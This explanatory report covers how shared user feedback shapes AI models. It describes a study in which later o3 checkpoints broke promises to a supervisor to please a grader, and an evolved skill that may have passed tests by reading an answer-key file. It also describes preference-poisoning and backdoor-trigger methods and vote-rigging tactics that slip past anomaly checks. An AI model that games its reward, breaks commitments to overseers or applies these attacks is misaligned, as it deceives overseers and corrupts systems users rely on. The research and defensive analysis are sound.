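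Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, in which a grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that insisted on honesty. For the other copy, the documents reversed these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task.

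*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single training run. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they stated that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

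The same trend appeared in harmless matters of programming style. Across 14 coding tests where the grader wanted one convention and users or developers wanted another, later versions followed the grader more. When the documents described users and developers wanting different conventions, with no grader involved, the results changed much less between versions, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

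These results come from one training run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The grader was an automated program whose criteria conflicted with users' preferences. In a system that learns from live ratings, users help to determine the reward, so a reward-seeking model could earn more reward by looking for signs of what each user will approve of. That would make the targeting in the 2% experiment easier to learn, but Højmark and colleagues did not test this.

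## Fifty-five users against forty-five: what one shared reward does with conflicting preferences

In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the problem arose because a few users rewarded answers that harmed them. Even when every user is sensible and honest, a shared reward can serve people badly because they want different things. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision, explains much of what happens in such cases.

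Suppose an agent can make reversible changes to a user's files without asking (A), ask before each change (B), or refuse to make changes (C). Of 100 users, 55 care most about speed and rank the options A, B, C. The other 45 would rather do the work themselves than have the agent make unapproved edits, and they rank the options B, C, A.

A wins every head-to-head vote, by 55 to 45 against B and by 55 to 45 against C. The Borda count, an old voting rule, gives a different result. It awards 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third:

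| Option | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: change without asking | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B: ask first | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C: refuse | 0 | 45 | 45 |

B wins because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 people rank A last. Both results are reasonable interpretations of the same preferences, and an operator who trains one model for all 100 users will get one or the other.

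### Why the reward model follows the Borda count

A standard reward model, fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula, ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count. Suppose the operator collects equal numbers of comparisons for each pair of options, and users answer according to their rankings. A then wins 55% of its comparisons, B wins 72.5% (45% against A and 100% against C), and C wins 22.5%. These percentages are the Borda totals divided by 200.

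No set of three scores can reproduce the result of every pairing, so training produces scores that match each option's overall win rate instead. With A's score set to 0, B's is about 0.53 and C's is about −0.99. The fitted model therefore predicts that 63% of users prefer B to A, although only 45% do.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater followed. The model's scores rank the options in the same order as the Borda count if the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, the data are unlimited, and the model can give any option any score.

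Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time and deprives a few of information they need to afford college.

Hidden context also affects safety. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some raters compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the whole dataset, then tested them on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on the whole dataset.

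They also trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The operator can treat a wide range as a sign that raters may be applying different standards. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### How an unpopular option can decide the result

Nobody ranks refusal (C) first, but its presence decides the outcome. If the operator drops C, only the comparisons between A and B remain, and A wins them 55 to 45. The reward model now scores A higher, although no user has changed their mind.

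The operator can cause the same reversal by showing C less often. If more than about 69% of comparisons are between A and B, and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, A gets the top score. In live systems the options usually come from the current model, so its existing behaviour affects which preferences win. For example, a model that rarely refuses will produce few comparisons that include refusals.

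The Borda count also gives some users a reason to lie. Suppose 36 of the 55 falsely rank B last, making their order A, C, B. A then wins with 110 points to B's 109 and C's 81. With pairwise ratings, each of these users has to misreport only one comparison, by choosing refusal over being asked. They don't need to agree on how many should lie, because if all 55 did, A would still win with 110 points to C's 100 and B's 90.

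An operator would struggle to spot these ratings, because some people really would prefer an agent that does nothing to one that keeps interrupting them. The 36 are also not malicious in the usual sense, since they want an outcome that most users also want.

The lie works because training selects the highest-scoring option. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that instead chooses between two options about as often as its fitted scores predict. If the model meets the same choices in use as in training, it has the same average effect on users as drawing a rater at random, in proportion to the labels each supplied, and following that rater's choice. When raters answer consistently, lying no longer helps the 36 users. It would only make the agent refuse more often when the choice is between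 refusing and asking, and refusal is the option they like least.

### What the impossibility theorems imply

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions for every possible set of preferences:

- The group ranking is consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
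- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person always decides.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, which is why dropping C could reverse the order of A and B. Majority voting on each pair satisfies the third condition but can break the first. If three equal groups rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The 55 and the 45 produce no such cycle, so majority voting gives a consistent ranking for them. Arrow's theorem rules out a method that works for every population, but a method can still work for a particular one.

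The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that involve no chance and allow at least three options to win. Under any such rule, unless one person always decides the result, a voter can gain by misreporting their preferences in at least one situation. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens or whether a voter would know enough to exploit it. In the example, no single user can change the result by lying.

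An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, consider such theorems suggestive for language models but not decisive. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a model can give an enormous range of answers and changes while feedback is coming in. Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. It would not apply to a system that also used the strength of each user's preferences, though such a system would need a trustworthy way to measure that strength.

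Operators can still choose a voting rule within the limits of the theorems, and many do so without noticing. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) treat the penalty that a reward model minimises in training as the voting rule, and they design penalties that approximate two other rules. Copeland's rule counts how many head-to-head votes each option wins, and Kemeny's rule selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. Both would choose A in the example.

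### A vote for each person, session or organisation

So far each user has had one vote, but a system that simply pools its data gives each label one vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues' result then implies that a contributor's influence is their share of the labels.

Suppose the 55 users who want speed all work for one large company, and the other 45 work for nine small firms with five users each. Each user at the large company runs three times as many sessions as each user at a small firm, and every session counts as one ranking.

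| One vote for each | Votes for A, B, C | Votes for B, C, A | Borda points (A, B, C) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 55 | 45 | 110, 145, 45 | B |
| Session | 165 | 45 | 330, 255, 45 | A |
| Organisation | 1 | 9 | 2, 19, 9 | B, with A last |

If each session counts as a vote, the company decides how the agent behaves at all ten organisations once it has just over two thirds of the votes. It reaches that share when its employees each use the agent about 1.64 times as much as other users do. This can happen without the company lying or even knowing that its sessions count.

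Counting sessions gives more say to people who depend on the agent, but also to anyone who automates their requests. Counting people treats users equally, but it gives someone who tried the agent once as much say as someone who uses it all day, and a person can open several accounts. Giving each organisation one vote stops a big customer from outvoting the small ones, but 55 people at the company then have no more say than five at a small firm, and a company could register its subsidiaries separately. An operator could also count sessions but cap any one customer's share of the total. In this example, any cap below two thirds would stop the company from deciding alone.

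Equal participation is still not enough if someone controls who rates what. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested this with recorded judgements of whether chatbot answers were unsafe. In one test, 104 people each judged three of 104 answers, with three judges per answer and a fixed gender balance on every panel. The researchers used people's past judgements to assign them to answers they were likely to call unsafe, then trained a model on the judgements those people had actually given.

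The resulting model flagged 72.37% of new answers as unsafe, compared with 15.64% for models trained under assignments that ignored past judgements. Every judgement was honest, and each person contributed the same amount in both cases. The effect varied widely. With a different split of the same data, the share rose only from 0% to 5.02%. An operator who chooses which users see a request for feedback has a similar power, and counting each group's ratings would not reveal how the operator used it.

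Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up answers on the spot, particularly to questions about values. Removing highly inconsistent raters from the study's data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, so this filtering is also a decision about whose votes count.

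### Adding up how much users care

One way to settle the conflict is to choose the option that does the most good in total. John Harsanyi argued for this in 1955. Suppose that individuals and society both make consistent choices under risk, as expected-utility theory requires, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, which are numbers for how much each person values each outcome. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses this argument to justify average utility as the training target.

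Comparisons record which option a user prefers but not by how much. Two sets of invented utilities show why this matters. In the first, the 55 users value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, so they hardly mind being asked. The 45 value B at 1, C at 0.4 and A at 0. The totals are 55 for A and 94.5 for B. In the second, being asked ruins the tool for the 55, who value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0. The 45 care little either way and value B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0.8. The totals are then 91 for A and 50.5 for B.

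Users' rankings are the same in both cases, so their comparisons will be too if they always choose the option they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always correctly rank options by average utility from such data, however much of it there is.

People's choices are usually less consistent than this, and those with a weak preference contradict themselves more often, so the inconsistency gives some information about how strong a preference is. But the standard method uses that information badly. Aouad and colleagues consider a population in which 70% of users slightly prefer an option and 30% strongly oppose it. If the option is worth 1 to each supporter and −10 to each opponent, its average value is −2.3. The supporters choose it 73% of the time and the opponents almost never, so it wins about 51% of comparisons and the reward model favours it.

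The sign estimator, their alternative to the standard method, makes the reward model match the majority's choice on as many pairs as possible. It ranks options by average utility if users' differences from the average are symmetrical. In a simulation with artificial users modelled on real people, it cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. But it would make the same mistake as the standard method in the 70/30 case, because the minority cares much more than the majority and the preferences are far from symmetrical.

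Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. Distortion depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each user supplies a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least 2.5 at this β, so in the worst case it achieves at most 40% of the best achievable average utility, even with unlimited users.

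Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no rival answer can beat in a majority vote, comes close to this limit. Standard preference tuning can do far worse, and for some ways of choosing which answers to compare, β doesn't limit its distortion. But a method with a good worst-case guarantee can still choose the worse option for a particular group of users. In the example, Nash learning would choose A, which is better under the second set of utilities but worse under the first.

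The main objection to Harsanyi's approach is that it needs a common scale for different people's gains and losses. His theorem doesn't supply that scale or determine how much weight each person should get. Asking users how strongly they feel would help only if they answered honestly, and the more their answers count, the more reason they have to exaggerate.

### Protecting the group that does worst

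A model can achieve a high total while serving one group badly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play two groups of raters with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70.4% of one group's choices. When the other group was twice as large, accuracy for the first group fell to 48.8%, slightly worse than guessing. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy was 42%, so the reward model favoured the answer that the minority liked less in most comparisons.

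Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts raters into groups with similar choices and trains a reward model for each group. It then repeatedly checks which group the language model is serving worst and trains it to do better for that group. In one test, the new model's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the larger group's standards and 60% of the time by the smaller group's. A model trained on a single reward from data with a ten-to-one majority scored 55.1% and 45.1%. The smaller group therefore gained a lot at no loss to the larger one, though this test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

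Such a rule can give a small group a veto. If a handful of users hated every option except refusal, the agent would have to refuse for everyone, even if all the other users found refusal useless. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The result also depends on how many groups the operator looks for. *MPO* (2025) notes that the method is expensive and that its training can be unstable.

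A less drastic version sets a minimum level of welfare for each person, which someone has to choose, and maximises the total above it. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on the preferences of 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset. Without a minimum, standard pooled training left some people worse off than if the model had picked its answers at random. Setting a minimum prevented this but lowered average welfare, and the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

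### Making it pointless to lie

All these approaches assume that the ratings are honest. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined what happens when raters try to influence the final model. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Neither MaxMin-RLHF nor maximising average welfare is strategyproof. For average welfare, they constructed a case in which one dishonest rater ruins the outcome for everyone else by claiming to care intensely about something that matters to nobody.

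However, a proof based on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible model when there are k raters. With 100 raters, it might achieve only 1% of the possible welfare. This is because such a method has to follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options, which in the worst case suits almost nobody.

They avoid this by accepting a small incentive to lie and assuming more about what people want. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of the agent's behaviour. Suppose five users want an agent to make 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10 changes before it checks with them. The average is 4.8, and the user who wants 10 can raise it to 10 by asking for 36. The median is 3, and that user can't raise it by asking for more.

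The guarantee holds only if preferences are a simple weighted sum of known features and the operator can adjust each feature independently. The method also needs many ratings from each person, and the number needed per person grows with the number of raters. The developers in Nam and colleagues' study rated far too few answers for this. A median also doesn't reflect how much people care, so using it can fail a minority with a lot at stake.

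Another option is for the agent to follow the wishes of a randomly chosen user, so that it makes changes without asking 55% of the time and asks first 45% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that under their assumptions nobody can gain by lying to such a system. Its worst-case losses are unlimited in theory, but they were moderate in four sets of real choices, including decisions about kidney allocation and food donations. For an agent that edits files, though, unpredictability is a serious drawback, because the 45 users who want it to ask first would never know whether it was about to.

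### Letting users have different agents

Some conflicts exist only because the operator asked everyone to name a favourite. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, instead asked 20 people in Malaysia which of three answers they found acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. For 85 of the 107 prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to a majority of the judges. On those prompts, a system that kept only the most popular answer would have discarded at least one other that most judges accepted.

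Where a real conflict remains, the operator may be able to avoid choosing a side by giving the 55 users an agent that goes ahead and the 45 one that asks. Everyone would then get their first choice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for this as a general approach. Gârbacea reasons that a model trained for the average user may suit no real person, and that personalisation can help people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. She cites gains of 15 to 30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models.

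A setting would be enough for a choice as simple as whether the agent should ask first, but learning subtler preferences takes more feedback than most users give. Personalisation also has risks, which Gârbacea says include filter bubbles, locking in a person's current values, and psychological manipulation. The models in Williams and colleagues' experiments were personalised in a sense, since they learned to treat gullible users differently. Gârbacea therefore proposes bounded personalisation, in which users can adjust their own agent but not the safety rules that apply to everyone.

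Personalisation also can't settle conflicts over things people share. If a user from the 55 and a user from the 45 work on the same files, an agent that edits without asking, as the first prefers, will make changes that the second never approved. Somebody has to choose a rule for those files, as well as the safety rules that no user can change. These rules bind people who disagree with them, so the operator still needs a way to combine conflicting preferences.

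## False ratings from a single user: the LLM Hypnosis experiments

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter in the style of a 19-year-old American and learned from the people it talked to. Some of them sent it racist and sexist messages, and Tay began posting similar ones to other users. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Tay is an early public example of users teaching a shared system to misbehave, but an imperfect one, because many of the offensive tweets came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, and Microsoft never made clear whether Tay had learned to do this or was programmed to.

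One person voting for false answers from an ordinary account would be harder to notice than Tay's attackers, who were numerous and worked in public. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; since revised and retitled) tested whether such a person could change a model that everyone shares. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for adding feedback meant to make a shared system learn something its operator would reject. Contributors can also poison a skill library by supplying misleading sessions, but these experiments used votes.

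Developers usually expect feedback from many honest users to outweigh feedback from one dishonest user. They also tend to assume that preference tuning changes a model's tone more than its knowledge, and that users can do little harm because they only vote on answers the model wrote.

### Votes for invented facts and insecure code

Hillel and colleagues mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, and checked their results on a second model of the same size. In the standard test, they trained the model on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of these, or 10%, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback. They trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), as Williams and colleagues had.

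The attacker could only write prompts and vote on the answers. The researchers assembled the attacker's examples themselves but checked separately that prompts alone could get a model to produce the false statements. This worked in 43% of attempts on GPT-5, and in 47% and 68% on the two small models.

| What the attacker wanted | Multiple-choice tests | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | Mostly unchanged |
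| Belief in fake financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | Mostly unchanged |
| Code with a security flaw | Rose to 53% | 60% had the flaw |

The two figures for the invented animal come from two versions of the attack. The security flaw was a setting that stops a program from checking whether it has reached the genuine website.

Each multiple-choice question had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. The 53% for insecure code is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing, and 65% is only moderately above chance. The change from 5% is still large, because the model had almost always rejected the invented animal before.

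For comparison, the researchers also put false statements directly into the training data, as an insider could. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. So preference tuning can change what a model presents as fact, and the other results were lower because the attacker had limited access.

The attacks barely changed the model's performance on general tests. On TinyMMLU, a short exam covering many academic subjects, its score stayed around 60% after the invented-animal attack and rose by about 2 points after the fake-news attack. An operator who relied on such a test would see no reason to hold back the update.

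To test whether the attack could be diluted, Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of false and ordinary feedback in the fake-news experiment. Most of the effect remained when the attacker's share fell to 1%. With 100 false examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack.

### Why number can matter more than share

Hillel and colleagues hypothesise that the false examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and doesn't counteract them. Simple arithmetic shows why this is plausible.

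Suppose each false rating moves the model one step towards believing in the animal, each honest rating about the animal moves it one step back, and a rating about anything else has no effect on that belief. If there are f false ratings and h honest ones about the animal, then

net push = f − h

Suppose the pool contains 100 false ratings about the animal and 10,000 honest ones about cooking, travel and spreadsheets. The net push towards the falsehood is 100, and it would still be 100 with a million honest ratings on those other subjects, which give the model more to learn but don't offset the false ratings. If 1% of the 10,000 honest ratings were about the animal, those 100 would cancel out the false ones.

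The attack's success therefore depends on the attacker's share of the feedback on one question, which can be 100% for an obscure subject, however large the pool is. A popular subject should be safer, because other users will ask about it and some will reward correct answers. The fake-news experiment did little to test this, because its ordinary feedback came from a general dataset.

In a much larger set of experiments, the number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on text that included a few documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents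 made up 0.00016% of the training text.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. But in both cases the attacker wrote the training text, which gives far more control than a vote.

Adding clean data can sometimes strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained only on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts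 that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between poisoned and clean examples. If every training example involves both number lists and Michael, the model cannot learn which one is linked to the hidden trait. Clean lists for other people let it link the trait to Michael rather than to number lists. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and clean data on unrelated tasks weakened it.

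These models learned from written examples, not ratings, so it's unclear whether votes could have the same effect. If they could, an operator might train a test model on one suspicious account's feedback, see no harm, and then add that feedback to a pool where it did damage.

### Where the attack was weak

The large effects on facts appeared only when the model had to choose between two statements. When Hillel and colleagues asked an open question, such as what the invented animal was, the model usually answered from its earlier training. This happened at every combination they tried of dataset size (1,000 to 5,000 examples) and share of false examples (10% to 40%). In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them false, 16% of answers showed the attacker's influence. People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so the 65% figure is a poor guide to how often a user would meet the false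 claim.

Insecure code was the exception, and for a coding agent it is the more worrying result. The researchers suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than making it accept a new fact. A model that has seen both safe and unsafe ways to write a program needs little feedback to shift towards the unsafe ones.

Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal attack with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers instead of single votes. They reported an effect of 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers, and described this as comparable to the KTO results, but it is far smaller than the 51% to 65% they found with KTO. The DPO results support the claim that the weakness is not unique to KTO, but they also suggest that operators can remove most of the effect through their choice of training method.

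Some theory supports that. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated bounds on how many false preferences an attacker needs. Their results suggest that when the attacker's goal is far from the model's original behaviour, DPO keeps the model closer to that behaviour than training through a reward model does. Making a model believe in a nonexistent animal is presumably such a goal. However, they compared DPO with reward models and not with KTO, so this can be only part of the explanation.

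Hillel and colleagues tried their prompts on GPT-5, a commercial model, but they trained only open models on false votes. A company may filter its feedback and may use votes differently. In the GPT-4o update, user ratings were one of several reward signals, whereas Hillel and colleagues trained their models directly on the votes. They also didn't test whether a false lesson would survive later updates. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

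### Rigging a leaderboard takes more votes

Public leaderboards for language models also depend on strangers' votes. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these choices into a ranking. A high rank can bring a company customers and funding, so some companies have a motive to cheat.

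In *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues simulated this on a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 dishonest votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and 23 models could gain more than ten. A gain of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. Many of the votes that helped the favoured model were cast in comparisons between other models. The Bradley-Terry ranking follows the Borda count, so a vote against a rival helps even when the rival is facing a third model.

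Other methods need no false votes, so checking whether each vote is sincere would not catch them. A manipulator can keep choosing prompts in a language that the favoured model handles unusually well, and then vote honestly. This raised models by up to 15 places. Submitting copies of carefully chosen other models to the leaderboard also raised models by up to 15 places, and combining the two methods raised them by up to 45.

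The number of votes needed grew roughly in line with the size of the leaderboard. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so if the same proportions hold, the gain that took 2,000 votes in the simulation would take about 100,000 there. A larger leaderboard is harder to manipulate because every voter judges the same limited set of models, so honest votes directly counter false ones. An attacker who wants a model to learn something obscure doesn't face this opposition from honest votes.

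### Limits on accounts and checks for odd votes

Defences against false votes have been tested more on leaderboards than in training. For *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with Chatbot Arena's developers, who at the time knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking. In a simulation, moving the fifth-placed model to first took about 3,100 false votes. But the site picks models at random, so the attacker had to enter about 206,000 prompts to cast those votes. At an illustrative limit of 100 prompts per account per day, one account would need more than five years. The site already had rate limits, bot protection and checks for malicious users, and it was adding a login.

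Limiting prompts would do less to protect a model that learns from votes, because an attacker who chooses the subject doesn't have to wait for the right model to appear. Capping the number of ratings each account can contribute to a round of training would be more useful. If the cap were five, an attacker who needed 100 false ratings in one round would need 20 accounts. Honest users would lose little, because most rate very few answers. Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, so their work doesn't show how well such a cap would hold up.

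Checks for unusual behaviour stop only careless attackers. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated a rule that suspends anyone who casts the same neutral vote 100 times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain from one simple form of cheating. A statistical test for abnormal voters caught some subtler strategies until the attacker made about a fifth of the votes look normal. Detection then fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain. The researchers also tried discarding votes that contradicted a model's past results, but the best rigging strategies still raised the attacker's model by more than six places.

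*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes monitoring systems that learn from ratings by recording how fast each source submits feedback and looking for sudden shifts, such as a 400% jump in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region. This should help against a crude campaign, but a hundred votes about an obscure subject might cause no visible shift, and there may be no earlier votes on that subject to compare them with.

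Another approach is to make training more resistant to false ratings. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that can withstand a limited number of reversed preferences. The operator still has to estimate how many false ratings to expect, which is difficult when one person can open many accounts.

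## A skill library built from eight users' sessions

When pooled feedback changes a written skill instead of a model's weights, the operator can test that one change before release by running the old and new versions on the same tasks. Ma and colleagues at AMAP, Alibaba's mapping business, built SkillClaw around such a test and published it in April 2026. In a short trial, scores rose in all four task categories they reported. However, their results give reasons to doubt their claim that the test keeps the shared library from getting worse.

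### How a session becomes a shared skill

SkillClaw works with OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, and with several similar agents. A small program on each user's machine records the sessions and uploads them to the group's shared storage. Later designs such as FederatedSkill try to avoid this upload.

A central server then groups the sessions by the skills the agent used, so that the evolver can compare them. Sessions that used no skill go into a separate group, where the evolver looks for procedures worth writing down.

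For each group, the evolver can refine the skill, create a new one, or skip the group if the evidence is too weak. It uses successful sessions to decide which parts of a skill to keep, and failed ones to decide what to fix. Its instructions require it to work out whether a failure came from the skill, from an agent that misused it, or from an unreliable tool, and to prefer skipping to a speculative edit. It must also save the old version with a note of the sessions that prompted the change.

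In one case, a user wanted a to-do list based on their recent Slack messages. The original agent downloaded every message in full and lost time because its tool settings had the wrong port number. The evolved skill contained the right port and had the agent scan previews first and open only the relevant messages.

At night, SkillClaw tests each candidate on users' idle machines. It selects relevant tasks from the day's sessions, runs them with the old and new versions, and has a language model compare the outcomes for task success and stability. If the new version does better, all users' agents receive it the next day. Otherwise, SkillClaw stores it without deploying it.

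### The six-day trial

Eight users worked simultaneously for six days on tasks from *WildClawBench* (2026), a set of 60 long assignments for agents that use software tools. Qwen3-Max, one of Alibaba's language models, ran the agents, wrote the skills and judged the nightly tests. Ma and colleagues report results for four of the benchmark's six categories.

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | When the score rose | Nights on which the test accepted new skill text |
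|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | Day 2 | 1 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | Days 2 and 4 | 1 |
| Creative work | 11.57% | 21.80% | Day 2 | 1 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00% | 32.00% | Day 5 | 1, 2 and 3 |

Much of the improvement came from basic facts about the agents' surroundings. The one skill accepted for creative tasks made agents check that the input files and folders were in place before starting, and the one for search tasks made them do a similar check that a file exists. A smaller test with three requests fits this pattern. After one round of evolution, the score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had lacked details such as where to put the file. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

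All eight users worked in the same benchmark environment, so a fact learned in one user's session was usually right for the others, whereas real users have different folders, tools and rules. Ma and colleagues report no comparison with eight separate libraries, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from pooling. The scores also come from the same benchmark that supplied the tasks for the nightly tests, so they don't measure performance on tasks the evolver had never seen.

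### Can a library that accepts only improvements get worse?

Ma and colleagues reason that because SkillClaw accepts only improvements, "the deployed skill pool does not degrade over time". This would follow if the test always identified improvements correctly, and if higher test scores meant better results for everyone.

The trial shows that the test is noisy. For five of the test's 24 decisions, the evolver had proposed nothing new, so the test measured the existing library again. It returned "accept" twice and "reject" three times. The two acceptances came just before the search score rose from 30.00% to 34.55% and the safety score from 24% to 32%. So the entire safety gain, and more than a third of the search gain, appeared without any new skill text. The three safety updates accepted earlier had left the score at 24%, so these scores can't show whether they helped. *WildClawBench* has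 only ten safety tasks, so a gain of 8 percentage points is less than full marks on one of them.

With so few tasks, the operator will sometimes accept a worse skill. Suppose the old version succeeds 60% of the time and the new one 50%, and the operator runs each on ten tasks. The new version will score higher about 25% of the time. With 100 tasks, the chance falls to about 7%.

Noise also affects the reported trend. The daily scores are for the best library found so far, which is why the score for social tasks stays at exactly 60.34% for five days. Scores reported this way can't fall. If a library with a constant 30% success rate were tested six times on the same ten pass-or-fail tasks, its best result would average 49%.

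A skill library can get worse even if nobody updates it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries that change with use, notes that tasks, tools and safety constraints drift after somebody writes a skill. For example, a skill that passed its test in April may contain an address that stops working in June.

More test tasks would reduce the noise, but the test would still measure only task success. In another of Ma and colleagues' cases, an agent had to run an image-recognition program whose files were not where it expected them. The evolved skill made the agent search nearby folders, where it found a file called gt_boxes.json. In image recognition, "gt" usually stands for "ground truth", the correct answers. The file may have been a legitimate input, and Ma and colleagues present the search as better use of the available files. But the skill would do better on a test of task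 success whether the file was a legitimate input or an answer key.

The released software doesn't require the test. In the project's documentation, Ma and colleagues describe background validation as "optional and disabled by default". The standard version publishes the evolver's output straight to the shared store, which also leaves the library more exposed to deliberately misleading sessions. If an operator turns validation on, the example settings require approval from only one user's machine.

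### A fallback for refused uploads

One of the accepted safety skills shows how an improvement for one user could be unwelcome to another. Programmers use Git to track changes to their code, and a "push" uploads those changes to a shared repository. In some sessions, the push failed because the agent had no valid credentials. The evolver wrote a skill for this situation, in which the agent doesn't stop but saves the changes as a patch or bundle, a file from which somebody else can reconstruct them. A revision that passed the test on the third night added alternative ways to authenticate and a check for secrets in the code.

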